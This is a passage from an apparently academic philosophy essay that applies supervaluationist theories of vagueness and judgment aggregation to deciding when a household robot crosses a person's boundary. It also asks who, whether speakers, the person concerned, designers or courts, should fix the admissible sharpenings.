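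Cariani objects that quotas high enough to guarantee consistency are too cautious. Suppose 60 per cent of a group accept one complete set of opinions and 40 per cent accept the opposite set. With only two positions, it seems natural to adopt the more popular one, but under a quota above two thirds the group reaches no opinion on any question. This is a fair complaint about a group of people, each of whom should count once, but it is less clear what it means to count sharpenings.

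Suppose the ownership sharpening leaves open who owns an umbrella that Ana and her brother bought together, so someone replaces it with three versions that differ only about the umbrella. There are now five sharpenings, and three of them forbid moving the bicycle, so a question about the umbrella has changed the majority verdict on the bicycle. Under the unanimity test, whether moving the bicycle is permitted is still indeterminate, because splitting a sharpening this way does not change whether all the sharpenings agree about the bicycle.

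A designer could assign weights to prevent such effects, or avoid a quota altogether. *Quantitative supervaluationism* proposes replacing all-or-nothing supertruth with a property that sentences have to varying degrees. The robot could then report that moving the bicycle is permitted to a high degree. But it would still have to decide whether to move it, and a fixed cut-off for acting would bring back the problem with pairs.

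### When a majority is safe

A majority does work if the sharpenings differ only in where they set the cut-off on one scale. Suppose five sharpenings differ only in how much unmentioned brandy in a dessert crosses a guest's boundary, with cut-offs at one, two, three, four and five spoonfuls. Two spoonfuls cross the boundary on only two of the five sharpenings, so the majority permits them. Three spoonfuls cross it on three, so the majority forbids them. The majority verdicts always match those of the middle sharpening, with its cut-off at three, so they are consistent because that sharpening is.

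List and colleagues state the condition more generally. One must be able to put the sharpenings in a row so that, for every sentence, those that make it true are all to the left or all to the right of those that don't. They think this could hold for a single vague word such as "bald", but see no reason to expect it for several vague words together.

Ana's boundary fails the condition with just three sharpenings. Only the information sharpening forbids reading the note, so it must be at one end of the row. Only the ownership sharpening forbids moving the bicycle, so it must be at the other end. But only the access sharpening permits doing both, so it must also be at an end, and a row has only two ends.

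*Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) also allows different scales for different groups of questions, as when someone is left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. A robot could similarly use one scale for brandy and another for noise. Separate scales do not help if the robot must also decide whether to serve the dessert while playing loud music. One sharpening may be strict only about brandy, another strict only about noise, and a third relaxed about both. A majority then again permits each action but forbids doing both together.

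### Judging each sentence by itself

Independence is the most disputed of the five conditions. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, objects that a group should consider its members' reasons for accepting a statement as well as whether they accept it. He therefore requires independence only for basic statements, not those built with "and" or "or". The result is still a dictator if unanimous agreement on any statement must settle it, the group must reach a complete and consistent set of verdicts, and the statements have enough logical connections between them.

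Mongin criticizes the demand for unanimity because agreement can be spurious when people reach the same conclusion from opposite premises. The felling of the tree looks like an example, since it is wrong on every sharpening but the victim varies. Among people, such agreement is suspect because at least one side has made a mistake, and correcting it could destroy the agreement. But if, as supervaluationists hold, the deeds do not determine where the border runs, no sharpening needs correcting. And if the epistemic theory is right and one sharpening is correct, the felling is wrong on that sharpening too, whichever it is.

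Without independence, many rules become available, and some of them use majorities without producing contradictions. A premise-based rule takes the majority verdict on each single action and derives its verdicts on plans from those. For each step of the plan with the note, the bicycle and the laundry room, two of Ana's three sharpenings permit the action, so the rule permits the whole plan even though every sharpening forbids it.

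A sequential rule takes the questions in some order and lets earlier answers limit later ones. If the robot first asks about the note and then about the bicycle, the majority permits each, so the robot may do both. If it first asks about the pair, the majority forbids doing both. The majority then permits the note, so the bicycle is forbidden. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore decide whether the robot may move the bicycle. Dietrich and List show that when questions are connected in this way, only a quota of unanimity ensures that the order never matters.

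Another method is to choose the consistent set of verdicts with the fewest total differences from the sharpenings' verdicts. For the note, the bicycle and the pair, adopting the verdicts of any one of Ana's sharpenings gives four differences, while forbidding everything gives five. The result is a three-way tie, and breaking it means choosing one sharpening as dictator for the case.

Cariani, who calls independence "normatively suspicious", lets the quota vary with the case and sets it as low as consistency allows. In the example with ten sharpenings, the quota can fall to 60 per cent, and the robot may do both actions. In Ana's house, the rule permits moving the bicycle if that is the only question. When the note in the shared folder and the pair are also under consideration, any quota of two thirds or less leads to a contradiction, so the rule gives no verdict on any of them and the robot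 loses its permission to move the bicycle.

Independence also underlies the complaint that supervaluationism allows an "or" statement to be true when neither part is true. More generally, the complaint is that supervaluationism breaks compositionality, the principle that the truth-values of a sentence's parts determine its own. List and colleagues explain that under independence we evaluate "P or Q" directly on each sharpening, without first reaching overall verdicts on P and on Q. Few rules of this kind respect compositionality, and the main exceptions are dictatorships.

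Compositionality holds on each sharpening and fails only for the overall verdicts. This is common when we summarise many cases. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent on Saturday and 50 per cent on Sunday, we can't work out the chance of rain on both days from those two figures alone, and few people think this is a defect of probability. Strong Kleene Logic keeps compositionality but, as we saw with the tree, it can make an action indeterminate even though every sharpening forbids it. Someone who thinks that truth must be compositional has a reason not to call agreement among all sharpenings "truth", but this doesn't justify a robot in ignoring the agreement.

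### What a quota costs

A designer who still wants a quota can give up closure and have the robot check every combination of actions separately, with a quota that rises as plans get longer. If the designer gives up independence instead, the verdict on one action can depend on which other questions the robot asks, or on their order. Restricting the test to matters measured on a single scale, such as doses of brandy, avoids both problems but leaves out most of what a boundary protects. Giving up global unanimity doesn't help, because the main additional rules it allows return the same verdicts whatever the sharpenings imply.

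The designer might also question whether the rule needs to handle every possible combination of verdicts, since the sharpenings of Ana's boundary are fixed. List and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for a single fixed set of verdicts, but they assume a condition stronger than independence and do not defend it. This condition requires two sentences that are true on the same sharpenings to receive the same overall verdict, even if they are unrelated. Mongin rejects a condition of this kind for groups of people. If a two-person group sided with one member on balancing the budget, it would also have to side with her on legalising marijuana whenever the two members disagreed on both issues. The designer might object that the condition rules out setting a lower quota for moving bicycles than for surgery.

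A designer who gives up sensitivity can ignore some sharpenings, but the rest must still be unanimous if the other four conditions hold. This may be all that someone who asks for a quota wants. A 90 per cent quota can override a single absurd sharpening that forbids breathing near other people, but it may also override a sensible sharpening that is the only one protecting Ana's medical records. Removing the absurd sharpening from the list solves the problem without weakening the others, provided the designer can explain why it was never an admissible way of drawing a boundary.

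## Which sharpenings count as admissible

"Crosses Ana's boundary" could be sharpened to apply to everything the robot does, or to nothing it does. If every conceivable sharpening were admissible, both of these would be, and no action would be super-permitted or super-forbidden. Garrett (2020), in *Vagueness and the Logic of the World*, makes the same point about money. "Jeff Bezos is rich" is false on a sharpening that requires a trillion dollars, so a supervaluationist who wants the sentence to be true has to exclude that sharpening.

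Supervaluationists say surprisingly little about which other sharpenings to exclude. Fine officially treats "admissible" as a primitive, undefined notion. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, notes that even Keefe's book-length defence of the theory adds little beyond the demand that sharpenings respect penumbral connections. Still, Fine's theory implies that an admissible sharpening must keep the clear cases clear, respect the penumbral connections and decide every case.

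### The three conditions

For Fine, the first condition separates making a word more precise from changing its meaning. People have to refine their words as new questions come up, and it is convenient if statements they have already recorded as true stay true. For boundaries, the condition requires a sharpening to preserve every clear case, whether of crossing or of not crossing. A sharpening that leaves Ana's body outside her boundary fails, because a stranger who cut her open in her sleep would then not cross it. A sharpening on which breathing in the same room crosses her boundary also fails, because that is clearly not a crossing.

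Taken literally, both sharpenings fail this condition. The access sharpening allows anyone to take and keep a purse that Ana has left on the kitchen table, and the ownership sharpening allows the landlord to hide his own camera in the shared bathroom. Both acts are surely clear crossings, so each sharpening has to be revised to include the clear cases it misses. The revised versions still disagree about moving an unlocked bicycle a few metres and about reading a note in a shared folder, because those cases are not clear. The verdicts on Ana's house therefore do not change.

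The second condition concerns penumbral connections. Fine calls them internal if they link borderline cases of one expression, as with one and two spoonfuls of brandy, and external if they link different expressions, as with Ana's garden and Carl's. His own examples include "if sociology is to be a science, then so is psychology". Such a connection does not settle any case by itself. Nobody has to call sociology a science, but anyone who does must also call psychology one.

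One such connection for boundaries is that if a locked box lies inside Ana's boundary, so do the letters she has locked in it. This excludes a sharpening on which the robot must not open the box but may read the letters through the lid with a scanner. A designer could easily write that sharpening by accident, for example by defining a crossing as the opening of a closed container. Another plausible connection is that if Ana's unlocked bicycle lies inside her boundary, then Carl's unlocked bicycle, in the same circumstances, lies inside his. A sharpening that protects what Ana owns but only what Carl locks is therefore inadmissible, even if either standard would be defensible when applied to both of them.

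These conditions do not require a sharpening to be sensible in any other way. On one sharpening, moving Ana's bicycle crosses her boundary only on odd-numbered dates. This sharpening keeps the clear cases and leaves nothing undecided, so the only way to exclude it is to claim a further penumbral connection, that the date makes no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people also judge ways of making a word precise by their simplicity and fruitfulness, and sometimes accept a change to the clear cases in return. Fine's theory does not include this trade-off, so under the strict rule the robot can lose a permission it would otherwise have.

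The third condition excludes "Ana's boundary includes everything she owns" unless the sharpening also specifies who owns the umbrella she and her brother bought together. A complete sharpening must also settle how many boundaries there are. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, describe an arid region with a slightly moister valley running through it, which some people count as one desert and others as two. If Ana and her brother rent adjoining rooms with a door between them, it may also be unclear whether they have one home or two, and this matters when he lets the robot through the door.

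Garrett doubts that we can always make a vague term completely precise. We might define "bald" by counting hairs, but "hair" is vague too. If we define a hair by its keratin molecules, it may be vague whether two molecules are attached to each other, and perhaps every further definition will also contain a vague term.

Fine argues that complete sharpenings exist. He assumes that any remaining borderline case can still be settled later, whatever we have decided so far, and that an endless series of admissible decisions always has an admissible limit. Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, then implies that we can extend every partial sharpening to a complete one. For readers who reject these assumptions, Fine offers a version of his theory that uses only partial sharpenings. A robot's designers hardly need either the argument or the alternative version, because the robot chooses among finitely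 many actions at a time and they have to make "hair" precise only as far as those actions require.

Garrett's other worry is that some words may have no admissible sharpening. Any exact sum of money looks wrong as the cut-off for "rich". If every exact way of drawing a boundary were wrong in the same way, the set S of admissible sharpenings would be empty and the test would be useless. A supervaluationist, who never claims that any one sharpening is correct, can reply that a cut-off may be wrong as a statement of what "rich" means and still be admissible as a way of completing its meaning.

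### One concept or three

The access, ownership and information sharpenings may seem to express three different ideas, about control, property and privacy, that share the word "boundary". If they do, the word is ambiguous, and a designer should ask which idea people mean before applying any theory of vagueness.

Fine compares a vague word to an unfinished picture and an ambiguous word to several pictures laid on top of one another. People who use an ambiguous word can tell its meanings apart, whereas the sharpenings of a vague word all extend a common basis. The repaired sharpenings of Ana's boundary have such a basis, since they agree about her body, the purse and the hidden camera. Someone who rejects the repair and insists that taking an unlocked purse crosses no boundary probably has a different concept of a boundary.

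Sentences that use a word in two senses provide more evidence about whether the word is vague or ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes David Lewis's sentence "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", which makes sense if "bank" changes its meaning halfway through. Vague words don't easily change meaning in this way. Someone who says "The robot crossed Ana's boundary twice, by riding off on her bicycle and by reading her letters" is counting two events of one kind, but nobody would say that a town with a riverside and a branch of Barclays has two banks, except as a joke. This suggests that "boundary" expresses a single concept, but it is not conclusive, because a person who learns that others tie boundaries to locks may reply that she meant property all along, which is how people clear up an ambiguity.

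Under the strict rule, using several boundary rules instead of one makes no difference to what the robot may do. Suppose the designer uses three rules, about access, ownership and information, each with its own set of sharpenings. A robot that follows all three strictly may take only those actions that every sharpening in all three sets permits. A single strict rule that pools the sharpenings permits the same actions.

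Under the lenient rule, the robot may move the bicycle if the sharpenings are pooled, because the access sharpening permits it, but not if the three rules are kept separate, because every version of the ownership rule forbids it. A designer who wrongly pools the three concepts would therefore let the robot treat a clear violation of one rule as an open question about another.

Bennett and Gomez Alvarez's formal model can keep track of both levels. It contains a set of admissible sharpenings and, within it, smaller sets called standpoints, each made up of the sharpenings that fit one point of view. They intend the model for differences of definition and opinion as well as for vagueness. A robot using it could record that moving the bicycle definitely crosses Ana's boundary from the ownership standpoint, but that it is indeterminate overall whether it does. The designer would still have to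 choose whether to apply the lenient rule to each standpoint or only to the whole set.

### What the causal definitions leave open

Critch's measure of infiltration and Davidad's account of piercing a boundary as a failure of prediction exclude some sharpenings, but they don't reduce the list to one. For example, Davidad counts hearing as an ordinary channel, which rules out a sharpening on which every audible sound crosses Ana's boundary.

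But these definitions apply only after someone has divided the world into an inside, a boundary and an environment. Someone outside Ana's boundary who moves her bicycle changes the inside if the variables there include the bicycle's position, but not if they include only the state of her body. The mathematics works equally well in both cases. A sharpening must also specify how much infiltration is too much, which Critch leaves open.

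The note in the shared folder raises another problem because information about Ana's health left her when she told someone, and the robot reads it from a piece of paper. A definition that counts only infiltration therefore permits reading the note. A definition that also counts exfiltration, the outward leak, must specify whether it covers only the first leak or every later copy. The causal definitions replace a vague question about crossing with clearer questions about variables and thresholds, and a sharpening is a set of answers to those questions.

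### Adding and dropping a sharpening

Adding sharpenings can only shrink the sets of super-permitted and super-forbidden actions and enlarge the set of indeterminate ones, which are neither. Let S be the original set of sharpenings, and let T contain everything in S and at least one more. If every sharpening in T permits an action, then so does every sharpening in S, so any action that is super-permitted under T was already super-permitted under S. The same reasoning applies to super-forbidden actions.

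If we add one sharpening, a super-permitted action loses its status exactly when the new sharpening forbids it, and a super-forbidden action loses its status exactly when the new sharpening permits it.

Suppose someone adds a noise sharpening to Ana's three. It includes every boundary crossing that the access sharpening includes, plus any noise Ana can hear. She is at home, and vacuuming is the only task the robot can't do silently.

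| Action | Noise sharpening | Verdict with three sharpenings | Verdict with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming the shared hall | forbidden | super-permitted | indeterminate |
| Reading the note in the shared folder | permitted | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Moving Ana's unlocked bicycle | permitted | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Opening Ana's locked diary | forbidden | super-forbidden | super-forbidden |

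Vacuuming was the only one of the four actions that the strict rule allowed, and the robot may now do none of them.

Under the lenient rule, adding a sharpening has the opposite effect. A version of the noise sharpening that protects only Ana's body and hearing would forbid even the slightest sound but permit the robot to open her diary silently. Whether opening the diary is a crossing would then become indeterminate, and a robot that follows the lenient rule could read it. The first condition prevents this if opening someone's locked diary is a clear crossing.

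The same condition might exclude the noise sharpening. If vacuuming a shared hall in the daytime clearly does not cross a boundary, then a sharpening that forbids it is inadmissible. But someone who works nights and sleeps until three may think the case is not clear. Disputes about which sharpenings to admit often become disputes about which cases are clear, and these raise the question of who has the authority to settle them.

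Dropping a sharpening has the opposite effect. Without the information sharpening, both remaining sharpenings permit reading the note, so reading it becomes super-permitted. The rule is still "do only what every admissible sharpening permits", but it no longer protects the privacy of Ana's health.

Someone who checks only a few familiar cases can also miss such a change. If the access sharpening is dropped from the original three, all four actions in the table keep their verdicts. But only the access sharpening put the locked laundry room off limits, so the robot may now go in. A designer can drop a sharpening without loosening the strict rule only if every action that sharpening forbids is also forbidden by at least one other on the list.

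The word "admissible" is itself vague. If we may draw the line for noise at 100 decibels, then presumably we may draw it at 99, and repeating this step takes us down to the faintest sound Ana can hear. Garrett argues in the same way that it is vague which cut-offs for "tall" are permissible. According to Weatherson, Keefe accepts that "admissible" is vague and applies supervaluationism to it too, by considering the ways of making it precise. Garrett objects that we then have to ask which of those ways are admissible, and so on forever. Weatherson objects that there is exactly one set of admissible sharpenings on every way of making "admissible" precise, so by Keefe's own standard it is true that there is exactly one such set, which she denies. In an early paper, Fine considers treating anything that "smacks of being a borderline case" as a clear borderline case. A robot under the strict rule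 would then count every doubtful sharpening as admissible and lose some permissions as a result, though its designer must still decide where doubt begins.

### Whether a sharpened word keeps its meaning

All this assumes that a sharpening tells us something about the original vague word, which Fodor and Lepore (1996) deny in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*. Suppose Al is a borderline case of "bald" because he has hair on one ninth of his head. No discovery could show that he was clearly bald after all, because baldness has no hidden nature for science to find. So it is a conceptual truth, one that follows from what "bald" means, that nothing settles whether a man with that much hair is bald.

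Supervaluationists require sharpenings to respect conceptual truths, so they exclude any sharpening on which a red thing is pink. Fodor and Lepore argue that, by the same standard, supervaluationists should exclude any sharpening on which Al is bald and any on which he is not, which would leave none. If the argument works for boundaries, the access and ownership sharpenings replace Ana's boundary with two other things, and we can learn nothing about hers from their agreement.

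Fodor and Lepore object to the natural answer that we can decide to count Al as bald. They reply that people can decide to count almost anything as almost anything, as when officials count ketchup as a vegetable for school lunches. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with a riddle that asks whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. A speaker can declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but he is then talking about something else that only sounds like decapitation.

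Fine anticipated part of this objection. He distinguishes a word's actual meaning, which determines its clear cases, from its potential meaning, which consists of the possibilities for making it more precise. We grasp both when we understand the word. Someone who knows what "bald" means already knows that the line could be drawn on either side of Al, so drawing it on either side develops the meaning rather than replacing it.

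Fodor and Lepore reply that a word keeps its meaning only if its conceptual truths survive, and that preserving its clear cases is not enough. They compare two changes to the calendar. If the government skips a day, so that the third of next month is a Tuesday instead of a Monday, some clear cases of "Tuesday" change but the word keeps its meaning. If the government introduces a six-day week in which Wednesday follows Monday, the names of the days change meaning, because it is a conceptual truth that a week has seven days.

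Fine's treatment of "definitely", which requires truth on every sharpening, offers a better reply, at least if we set aside the vagueness of "admissible". Al is bald on some sharpenings and not on others, so even on a sharpening where he is bald, he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. The conceptual truth that Fodor and Lepore want to protect therefore holds on every sharpening, just as "nothing red is pink" does. It conflicts with "Al is bald" only if we assume that whatever is true is definitely true, and supervaluationists reject this assumption for truth on a single sharpening.

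Fodor and Lepore would then ask how truth on a sharpening relates to ordinary truth. If it is a technical notion with its own rules, they see no reason why a sentence that is true on every sharpening should be true in the ordinary sense. This is a serious question for a theory of meaning, but a robot's designer can leave it open. She can grant that each sharpening is a new, precise rule that might replace the vague one. A robot that does only what every sharpening permits will comply with whichever one people later adopt, which is a good reason to build it that way. But she cannot infer that the robot has never crossed Ana's boundary in Ana's sense of the word.

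Eklund (2001), in *Supervaluationism, vagueifiers, and semantic overdetermination*, raises a related difficulty about words such as "roughly", which he calls vagueifiers. "One metre from Ana's desk" is fairly precise, and adding "roughly" makes it vague. Suppose Ana tells the robot to stay roughly a metre away while she works. A sharpening might take this to mean at least 93 centimetres. But the only function of "roughly" is to make things less exact, so a sharpening that turns it into an exact distance seems to cancel its meaning instead of completing it.

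A supervaluationist could say that a sharpening need not preserve the function of "roughly", but would have to explain why it must preserve the link between "red" and "pink". Eklund thinks that any way around the problem has a serious drawback. He still holds that a vague word has many acceptable interpretations, but suggests that this is because its meaning is overdetermined, with too much meaning rather than too little. This would change the boundary test's reason for admitting a sharpening more than its procedure. The robot would still compare the verdicts of many interpretations, but it would include the ownership interpretation because the way people use "boundary" already supports it, not because it fills a gap.

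### Fine's later view

Fine eventually gave up supervaluationism. In *The possibility of vagueness* (2015), he argues that vagueness belongs to a range of cases and not to any single case. He compares it to a row of uneven stepping stones, in which no stone is uneven by itself.

His argument uses a series of men with more and more hair, but it works equally well for a series of desserts with zero to twenty spoonfuls of brandy. Suppose we must say of each dessert whether serving it without mentioning the brandy crosses the guest's boundary. We can't answer "yes" every time, because the dessert without brandy is harmless, or "no" every time, because twenty spoonfuls are too many. Answering "yes" for one dessert and "no" for a stronger one makes no sense. The only remaining option is to answer "no" up to some number of spoonfuls and "yes" above that number.

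Supervaluationists count complete answers of this last kind as sharpenings and hold that one or another of them is right. Fine now denies them all, because each draws a sharp line between one spoonful and the next, and he thinks anyone who believes there is no such line should say so. On his new view, the series is indeterminate because every complete set of answers is false.

This amounts to denying that each dessert in the series either crosses the boundary or does not. Classical logic does not allow that denial, so Fine adopts a weaker logic. Even in that logic, he cannot deny this of a single dessert, because he would have to deny both that it crosses the boundary and that it doesn't, which is a contradiction. So no single case can be indeterminate in this sense.

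Both results are bad for the boundary test. If every complete set of answers about brandy is false, requiring a sharpening to decide every case excludes all the candidates. And if no single case is indeterminate, the test cannot classify any single action as indeterminate. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Fine's 2020 book on the subject compares a complete set of answers to a spirit level with its bubble removed. Competent speakers must suspend judgement about some dessert in the series, but not about any particular one.

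The review also describes how someone who believes in single borderline cases could respond. If a book stands between two copies of another title, we know that at least one copy is misplaced, though we may not know which. Likewise, there may be a borderline dessert that nobody can identify. *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness* criticizes Fine's logic, arguing that his solution fails if the language also contains a word for "not" that obeys *reductio ad absurdum*, the rule that a claim is refuted by deriving a contradiction from it.

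Fine's argument also depends on a series of small steps, which not every borderline case has. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the two-headed man as a case of qualitative vagueness, where the doubt doesn't come from any quantity. The note and the bicycle in Ana's house seem to be cases of this kind. We are unsure whether her boundary includes unlocked property at all, and we do not reach the bicycle by small steps from something clearly inside that boundary. So the argument threatens the sharpenings for brandy and noise more than it threatens the difference between access and ownership.

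Even in the brandy case, a robot has to go further than Fine does. The review allows that someone who speaks "under administrative norms" ought to adopt a rule that makes it predictable when he will suspend judgement, though it regards such a rule as imposed from outside the language. A kitchen robot is in a similar position because it must either serve the dessert or not. If Fine is right, its designers can still list several possible limits on brandy and have the robot obey all of them, but those limits would be the designers' own regulations, not ways of completing what "boundary" already means.

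## Who decides which sharpenings count

Adding the noise sharpening stops the household robot from vacuuming the hall, and dropping the information sharpening lets it read the note about Ana's health. Whoever controls the list of sharpenings therefore controls much of what the robot may do. The conditions on admissible sharpenings limit this power, but people who accept them can still disagree about which cases are clear. The speakers of the language, Ana, the robot's designer, the courts or the robot itself could decide.

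### The language community

"Boundary" is an ordinary English word, so the obvious authorities on its meaning are the people who use it. A designer could describe a few hundred cases to a large sample of speakers and ask which are boundary crossings. Cases on which nearly everyone agrees would be clear, and cases on which they split would be borderline. This method doesn't require anyone to be especially wise or impartial, and the verdicts are unlikely to surprise the people they affect.

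*Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) uses a story to cast doubt on surveys of this kind. Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them data on how people in their community use the word "permissible". The couple, both expert philosophers of language, study the data all night and find that the community's usage fits only those sharpenings on which the abortion is permissible. They conclude, with relief, that it is permissible.

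Schoenfield objects that data about language cannot resolve a moral doubt. The couple could reasonably treat their neighbours' opinions as testimony from people who have thought about abortion, but in the story the data settle the matter by fixing what "permissible" refers to. Nobody would mind if the couple asked the anthropologist whether a man with thin hair was bald.

The story is aimed at moral realists who hold that moral facts belong to the basic structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks or says about them. Suppose such a realist says that "permissible" is vague only because our language is imprecise. If small changes in usage change what the word refers to, the anthropologist can settle moral questions. If they don't, something other than usage must keep the reference fixed. One exact property might attract the word so strongly that small changes in usage make no difference,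 but then the word has a sharp cut-off and its meaning is precise. If several properties attract it equally, usage can break the tie, and the anthropologist can again settle moral questions. Schoenfield also rejects the epistemic theory for moral words. She concludes that if this kind of realism is true and some moral questions are vague, the vagueness is in the world and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

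If the same were true of boundaries, no survey, vote or regulation could change which sharpenings are admissible. But philosophers who think moral vagueness is a feature of language have offered two replies.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, agrees that the reference of "wrong" does not change when usage changes a little. He argues that a word refers to whatever makes the main inferences people draw with it most rational. People infer from "that was wrong" that they should blame whoever did it. A community that calls slightly fewer things wrong, but still blames people for what it calls wrong, draws the same inference, so its word has the same reference regardless of which actions it calls wrong. "Wrong" can still be vague, because several exact properties may make the inference equally rational. Cutting off one person's arm to save five lives might have one of these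 properties and lack another. Sud admits that a realist must then believe in very many precise moral properties that differ only slightly.

*Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* (Wen 2024), by contrast, accepts that reference shifts. On this account, usage contributes to what a word refers to without controlling it, much as human activity contributes to global warming. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to an island, apparently because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. No one decided on the change. The anthropologist's folders therefore cannot settle what "permissible" refers to. But if usage contributes at all, the folders still contain some evidence about abortion merely because of how people talk, which seems nearly as odd as the original story. Wen concedes that robust realists may find the theory hard to accept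 and suggests that they adopt a more modest realism.

The story is less convincing for "boundary" than for "permissible". Schoenfield allows that some permissions depend on convention, since it is generally wrong to be rude for no reason and communities differ about what is rude. Many boundaries also depend on convention. If someone borrows a bicycle from a shared hall, whether they cross the owner's boundary depends partly on what housemates usually do. An anthropologist could help with that case, but not with the case of a stranger who cuts open a sleeping man.

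Dougherty contrasts words such as "bald", whose reference depends entirely on linguistic convention, with natural-kind words such as "orangutan", whose reference depends partly on the structure of the world. Critch hopes that "boundary" is more like "orangutan". Lakin quotes him as saying that boundaries probably "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences do. If Critch is right, polling English speakers about what counts as a boundary makes as little sense as polling them about which apes are orangutans. His view is plausible for the skin but much less plausible for the bicycle.

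Even where convention decides, a survey shows only what people mean by a word, and the robot's rule may need to protect more than the word covers. Suppose people in Ana's town never describe reading a lodger's letters as crossing a boundary. Their usage supports a list of sharpenings that lets the robot read those letters, although the lodgers could fairly complain about the usage itself. The designer also has to choose whether to survey the household, the town or everyone who speaks English. And if 3 per cent of respondents say a spoonful of brandy is harmless, someone must decide whether they have a sharpening of their own or have misunderstood the question.

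### The person whose boundary it is

Ana knows things about her own case that no survey would reveal. She may work nights and sleep until three, or the bicycle may have belonged to her late father. She is also the one who suffers if the list leaves something out. These are good reasons to let her decide what her boundary includes.

But nothing would then stop her from widening her boundary. She could declare that it includes the whole hall, the smell of other people's cooking and any mention of her name. Each declaration would add a sharpening, which under the strict rule can only remove permissions. If all her housemates had the same power, any of them could stop the robot from carrying Ana's shopping up the stairs.

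Critch's claim that boundaries are not mere preferences offers a way to limit this power. If he is right, Ana does not acquire a boundary against cooking smells just by disliking them. Lakin describes membranes as things that maintain themselves despite outside disturbances, and gives the example of a bacterium that controls what passes in and out. By this standard, Ana can extend her boundary by closing a door, encrypting a file or fitting a lock. If she locks her bicycle, the access sharpening forbids moving it, as the ownership sharpening already did. She has changed the facts the sharpenings apply to without changing the list of sharpenings.

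But this standard favours people who can keep others out. A baby or a man with advanced dementia maintains few defences beyond the skin. They may depend most on the sharpenings that protect them without any effort of their own, and they cannot object when someone proposes to drop one.

Ana's word should probably carry the most weight as evidence about her circumstances, such as the hours at which she sleeps. She also has a strong claim to be heard before anyone drops a sharpening that protects her. Neither of these requires giving her unlimited power to add sharpenings. She can still relax her protection in a particular case by consenting to the action.

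### The designer as supervisor

Somebody has to write the rule before the robot is switched on, usually its designer or the company that operates it. MacFarlane's theory in *Vagueness as Indecision* makes this arrangement look quite natural. He imagines a new worker in a plant that sorts apples by size. The supervisor picks up an apple 84 millimetres across and says, "This is a large one." The worker can already see how big the apple is, so he learns nothing about its size. On MacFarlane's account, the supervisor has offered him a plan to count apples of that size and above as large, and he adopts it.

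The supervisor can still call an 83-millimetre apple large or not large without contradicting what she has said so far. MacFarlane means "indecision" literally. People can be undecided about where "large" begins, just as they can plan a trip to Berlin without having decided between the train and the bus.

MacFarlane agrees with supervaluationists that we should consider every open way of drawing the line. But he thinks a statement that holds on all of them is one the speakers have accepted, and that supervaluationists are wrong to equate this with truth. A supervaluationist should presumably not assert a borderline statement, since it isn't true, while for MacFarlane asserting it is a way of proposing to settle the case. The robot could suggest to Ana that moving an unlocked bicycle doesn't count as crossing her boundary. If she agreed, they would rule out every sharpening on which it does.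 Her agreement would go further than consenting to one ride, because it would also settle later cases.

On this view, choosing sharpenings is a practical decision, and people can make it badly by deciding too early. MacFarlane describes a college admissions office that wants between 90 and 100 students. If it fixed a cut-off score before reading the applications, it might admit too many students or separate applicants with almost identical scores. A designer who chooses sharpenings before seeing the robot at work in a shared house could make a similar mistake.

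The comparison with the apple plant fails because the manufacturer lacks the supervisor's authority. The worker accepts the supervisor's plan because he works for her and wants to sort apples as she does. Ana does not work for the robot's manufacturer, which earns more from a robot that can do more and so has a reason to keep the list short. Her neighbour Carl did not even agree to have the robot nearby. Also, apples have no interests that sorting could harm, while the robot's decisions can harm Ana and Carl.

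*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers have chosen written rules for AI so far. Its main example is Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. The developers first used an ad hoc list they had drawn up for research. A later project consulted about 1,000 American adults, who submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. This gave more people a say in the rules but did not make the rules precise. He and colleagues object that phrases such as "most acceptable" give a model no clear guidance, and that some of the public's proposals contradicted one another.

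They also point out that legislatures leave records of their debates, which courts can consult when a law is unclear, while people who write AI principles leave nothing comparable. A designer could easily fix this by writing down why each sharpening is on the list and who objected to it.

Another experiment they describe used John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", asking people to choose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them. Participants became more concerned about fairness and protecting the worst off. Someone who did not know whether she would own the robot or the bicycle would have less reason to leave out the ownership sharpening.

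### Courts and regulators

In the New York whale-oil case, an inspector of fish oil claimed $75 for gauging, inspecting and branding three casks. List and colleagues observe that if the everyday and zoological readings of "fish" are both admissible, supervaluationism implies that it is neither true nor false that whale oil is fish oil. The court still had to decide whether the defendant owed the money. It chose the everyday reading and found for the inspector. The word in this case was ambiguous, but a court also has to choose a reading when a word is vague.

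Courts have several advantages over a designer. They hear both sides, and a higher court can correct them. They also generally follow earlier rulings, so each decision can rule out some sharpenings for later cases. A doctrine mentioned by He and colleagues allows American courts to disregard a provision where applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse.

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that no legal system could eliminate vagueness. If he is right, legislators and regulators cannot remove the problem in advance by writing precise rules. A law must regulate violence and public disorder, for example, and any precise list of what the police may do in a riot would be too rigid to fit the circumstances or too long for an officer to use. Precise wording can also leave doubts. An Ontario regulation forbade people to take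 bullfrogs unless the tibia, a leg bone, was at least five centimetres long. Endicott asks what a court should do about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape.

Precision can make a law more arbitrary. A time limit for prosecution that suits shoplifting would be too short for stock-market fraud. If a regulator replaced "do not cross anyone's boundary" with "do not move anything that belongs to someone else", a robot could not pick up a guest's coat from the floor.

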